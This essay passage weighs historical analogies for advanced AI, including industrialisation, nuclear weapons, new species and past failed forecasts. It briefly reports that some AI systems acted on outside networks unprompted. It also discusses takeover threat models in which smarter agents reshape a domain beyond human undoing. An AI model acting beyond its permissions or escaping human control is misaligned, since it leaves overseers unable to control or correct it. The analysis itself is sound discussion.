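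His examples don't include the Industrial Revolution, but it would fit well among them. "AI is the next Industrial Revolution" sounds like a claim about how large the change will be, but most listeners will also take it to mean that their descendants will be rich. They would react differently if it made them think of a weaver in 1833.

Tooze's main example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. He thinks it is a poor match for the AI race because the American government could have cancelled the bomb without hurting investors, whereas AI now supports an enormous amount of private wealth and debt. This is a good objection to inferring that the people in charge could stop if they decided to. It doesn't affect another reason for the comparison, that scientists in both cases thought they might be building something catastrophic.

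Tooze's charge is less convincing as a claim about analogies in general. Many people compare humans to the horses that tractors replaced, which is not a soothing comparison. Warnings can also have hidden endings, because a listener who accepts the comparison with horses has accepted most of the conclusion. Tooze also uses comparisons himself, describing the present as a mixture of several films, including *Dr Strangelove* and *The Big Short*.

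Brianna Rosen, who runs a cyber technology policy programme at Oxford and previously worked at the White House, also thinks that past revolutions are poor guides to AI's speed and scale. Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* reports her views and adds that the familiar comparisons give us a false sense of security that we already know how to handle another big shift. Rosen worries that governments can't see much of what the leading companies are building and lack the technical staff to oversee it.

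That worry is easier to assess than a general claim about speed, because AI has been fast in some respects and slow in others. British governments took 62 years after the founding of Cromford mill to appoint factory inspectors. The eventual success of factory reform is reassuring only if governments will have a similar amount of time to respond to AI, or will now act much faster, and the reform itself is not evidence for either assumption.

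### Listing likenesses and differences

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught American officials how to use history, accepted that people in a hurry will use analogies regardless of advice. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they recommended first writing down what is known about the present situation, what is unclear and what is only presumed. The next step is to take the past case that keeps coming to mind and list how it resembles and differs from the present one before drawing any conclusion.

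One of their examples was the swine flu scare of 1976. A young soldier died at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and the virus resembled the one that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. President Ford's government decided to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated in about ten weeks, but the epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after some recipients developed a rare form of paralysis.

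The viruses were similar, and the similarity was alarming. But anyone listing the differences would have noted that the 1976 virus had infected a couple of hundred soldiers and hadn't spread beyond the base, and that doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that killed many victims in 1918. These differences suggested making the vaccine, storing it and waiting to see whether the disease spread, though they didn't prove that vaccination was a mistake.

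Some experimental evidence supports the routine. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict how eight real conflicts, such as strikes and takeover battles, had ended. Experts who used their unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, barely better than the 28% expected from guessing. Others listed similar past cases, rated how similar each was and noted how it ended, and forecasts based on their lists were right 46% of the time. Accuracy reached 60% among those who could think of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one. These results may not carry over to advanced AI, because industrial revolutions are much rarer than strikes and nobody has direct experience of two.

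Psychologists have also found that once people match up the parts of two situations, differences between the matching parts tend to "pop out" (*Analogy*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). For example, anyone who matches the uranium in a nuclear programme with the weights of an AI model will soon notice, as Makrehchi does, that the weights spread much more easily. So a person who works through a bad analogy may understand AI better than someone who refuses to compare it with anything.

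Some writers on AI already work this way. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator describes similarities and differences between the current AI boom and the expert systems boom of the 1980s. Expert systems were programs that applied rules engineers had gathered from human specialists, and some saved companies a lot of money before the market collapsed. RAND's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in the same way. It pays particular attention to whether a government has to control physical things, such as reactors, or non-physical things, such as code.

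Rejecting all precedent can also mislead us. In the late 1990s, many investors decided that the internet had made old ways of valuing companies obsolete. They were right that the internet would change the economy, but the Nasdaq share index still fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. People who say that AI is unlike anything before must still base their expectations on something, usually theory or intuition, which have no better a record than precedent. Few technologies are also new in every respect. Even if AI does research by itself, companies still have to raise money, obtain planning permission for data centres and persuade customers to pay.

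### Rivals to the Industrial Revolution

If we should list likenesses and differences, we also need to decide which past cases to include. Forecasters call this the reference-class problem. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* asks whether the right class is technological revolutions or the appearance of a new and smarter species. It adds that either class has so few cases, with so many differences between them, that our views on what is changing could easily outweigh the historical record.

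People often choose the reference class that suits what they already believe. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) studied arguments between those who expect AI to transform the world and those who doubt it. It traced their apparently technical disputes, over matters such as the supply of data and computing power, to disagreements about whether anything non-biological can be intelligent, how far ahead one can sensibly predict, and how technology develops over the long run.

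The main alternatives to industrialisation as an analogy for advanced AI are nuclear weapons and new intelligent species. People propose the second because AI systems can act on their own, while a steam engine does only what its operator sets it to do. In 2026 AI developers reported that some of their systems had acted on outside networks without being asked to. We can't learn about this behaviour by comparing AI with machines that never did such a thing.

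**Nuclear weapons** resemble advanced AI in that both could cause a global catastrophe, some of the creators of each issued warnings, and rivals feel that stopping is too risky. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The nuclear arms race was only between superpowers.

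The comparison with nuclear weapons offers some hope. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Treaties, pressure from allies and the difficulty of making enriched uranium or plutonium all helped. Inspectors can look for the large plants that produce these materials. A large data centre is also hard to hide, so inspectors might be able to monitor the training of a leading model, but they couldn't easily track copies of the model afterwards. Nuclear weapons also have no customers outside a few governments, while AI is useful to almost everyone every day, so people would give up more under any limit on AI. Finally, a warhead can't choose targets or leave its silo on its own, so deterrence, to the extent that it worked, did so by frightening the people who gave the orders. It might not work on an AI system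 that acts without orders.

The business scholar Amar Bhide (2024) rejects the comparison altogether. He thinks AI is more like telephones and vaccines, which improved slowly as a huge number of people worked on them, with no one in command. His description fits how firms adopt AI but not how the leading models are made, since a few companies control those models and improve them within months. All his examples also succeeded without a catastrophe, so we can't use them to estimate how likely one is.

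**A new intelligent species.** *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues that when a smarter and better organised agent enters a domain, it typically rebuilds the domain to suit itself, and those already there can't undo the result. According to the Hoover Institution summary, Lowenstein's paper on the horse argues that competition between several superintelligent systems probably wouldn't protect people, though it admits that the analogy has limitations.

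The best-known precedent is the arrival of modern humans in Europe. Neanderthals had lived there for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared around 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans settling there. But it isn't clear that modern humans were more intelligent. Neanderthals lived in small, inbred groups and may have been vulnerable to a changing climate or to being outnumbered. Human conquests are also unclear precedents. The Spanish who conquered Mexico belonged to the same species as the Aztecs, and they won with the help of smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies who had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs.

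The selection effect that applies to inventions also applies to introduced species. The rabbits in Australia are well known, but most species that people carry to a new place fail to establish themselves, and only a minority of those that succeed become pests.

AI also differs from any species in how it comes to exist. Natural selection gave animals a drive to survive and reproduce, while developers train AI systems on human writing and then adjust how they behave. Developers can also copy, examine and switch off a system, and it depends on power stations and chip factories that people run. But AI systems can multiply much faster than animals, and a company can give every copy the same new skill, whereas much of what an animal learns is lost when it dies.

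Unlike the industrial comparison, the species comparison raises the question of what happens if a system pursues aims of its own and is better than we are at achieving them. But we can't learn from it whether AI systems will have such aims or how likely people are to lose control. Experiments on actual AI systems are better evidence on both questions than what happened to the Neanderthals, because researchers can repeat the experiments and change one thing at a time.

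Makrehchi proposes five tests for whether AI is still following the familiar pattern of past technologies, which would make the choice of reference class less a matter of taste:

- whether simple trends still predict how well new models perform;
- whether AI systems improve their own training without human oversight;
- whether audits and incident reports reduce harm faster than harm grows;
- whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress;
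- whether labour markets, schools and the law can adapt within years, or are overwhelmed within months.

By late 2026, the fourth test still clearly supported the familiar pattern, since developers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars to get around those limits. The second test's result was becoming less clear, because AI was doing a growing share of AI research, though still under human supervision. Speed of adaptation was harder to judge because national employment figures had changed little, which could mean either that people were adapting or that there wasn't yet much to adapt to.

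### How such forecasts have done

Experts have confidently underestimated and overestimated new technologies, sometimes the same one. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". The first nuclear reactor was running nine years later. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would have electricity "too cheap to meter", but Americans still pay for electricity by the amount they use. Someone who remembered only one of these mistakes would be too quick either to believe bold predictions or to dismiss them.

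The record on AI is similarly mixed. Muehlhauser (2016) examined whether the field's past hype should make us discount current forecasts. He found that the most ambitious predictions came between 1956 and 1973, and that the boom of the 1980s focused more on useful expert systems than on human-level AI. So the popular image of experts promising human-level AI every decade since the 1950s is exaggerated. Forecasters have also been far too cautious. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well AI would score on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. Their central forecast was about 13%, but the best model scored 50%.

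Comparisons with past technologies have sometimes worked well. David correctly expected computers to raise productivity only after a delay, as dynamos had, and he could point to a cause.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and Regulatory Caution* (2023) used history more loosely. It placed fears about generative AI in a "tech panic" cycle, in which activists raise an alarm, politicians and journalists amplify it, and fear eventually peaks. Pew surveys found Americans much more concerned about AI in 2025 than in 2021. That doesn't refute the forecast, because the Center didn't say when the peak would come. But justified alarms also spread through activists, politicians and journalists, so an observer would see much the same stages whether or not the fear was justified. In 1925, public health experts correctly warned that lead in petrol would poison people, but the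 United States did not finish banning it from cars until 1996.

There have been fewer false alarms about doomsday than people suggest when they cite them, along with false alarms about jobs, as a reason to doubt warnings about AI. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds almost no fear before the 20th century that technology would end civilisation. The nearest case was the "coal question", the worry that Britain would run out of coal, and it made hardly any impression on the public. The economist William Stanley Jevons, who made the question famous in 1865, calculated that if British coal consumption kept growing by 3.5% a year, it would reach 2.6 billion tons by 1961. Britain's output peaked in 1913 at less than 0.3 billion. Jevons was right that such growth couldn't continue, which was his point, but he underestimated oil.

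Predictions of mass unemployment have a longer history. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* observes that worries about machines displacing workers have come up periodically ever since the Luddites. Some of the best-known forecasts about work since 1930 gave enough detail to check:

| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | John Maynard Keynes expected a 15-hour working week by 2030, with living standards four to eight times higher | Incomes in Britain and America have reached that range, but full-time employees still work about 40 hours |
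| 1964 | The authors of "The Triple Revolution", a memorandum to President Johnson, expected automation to leave a growing number of people permanently without work | American unemployment fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969 |
| 2013 | Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two | By 2023 there were about 20 million more jobs, and unemployment was below 4% |

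Frey and Osborne estimated what machines would be able to do. They did not predict that 47% of workers would lose their jobs, though many newspapers reported it that way. The 1964 memorandum is the clearest failure. It also relied on a historical comparison, arguing that the new era would differ from the industrial one as much as industry had differed from farming. In 1966 a commission appointed by Johnson looked at much the same evidence and concluded, correctly for the next half-century, that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work in general.

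This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who announces that mass unemployment is imminent. But the 1964 memorandum "The Triple Revolution" wrongly claimed that computers could already take over most production with little human help, when computers at the time could barely recognise printed letters. Its failed prediction therefore doesn't show what would happen to jobs if machines really could do most paid work. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, yet he expected people to remain employed because they would keep a comparative advantage in something. People did remain employed, but since the machines he predicted never arrived, that doesn't show that his argument was right.
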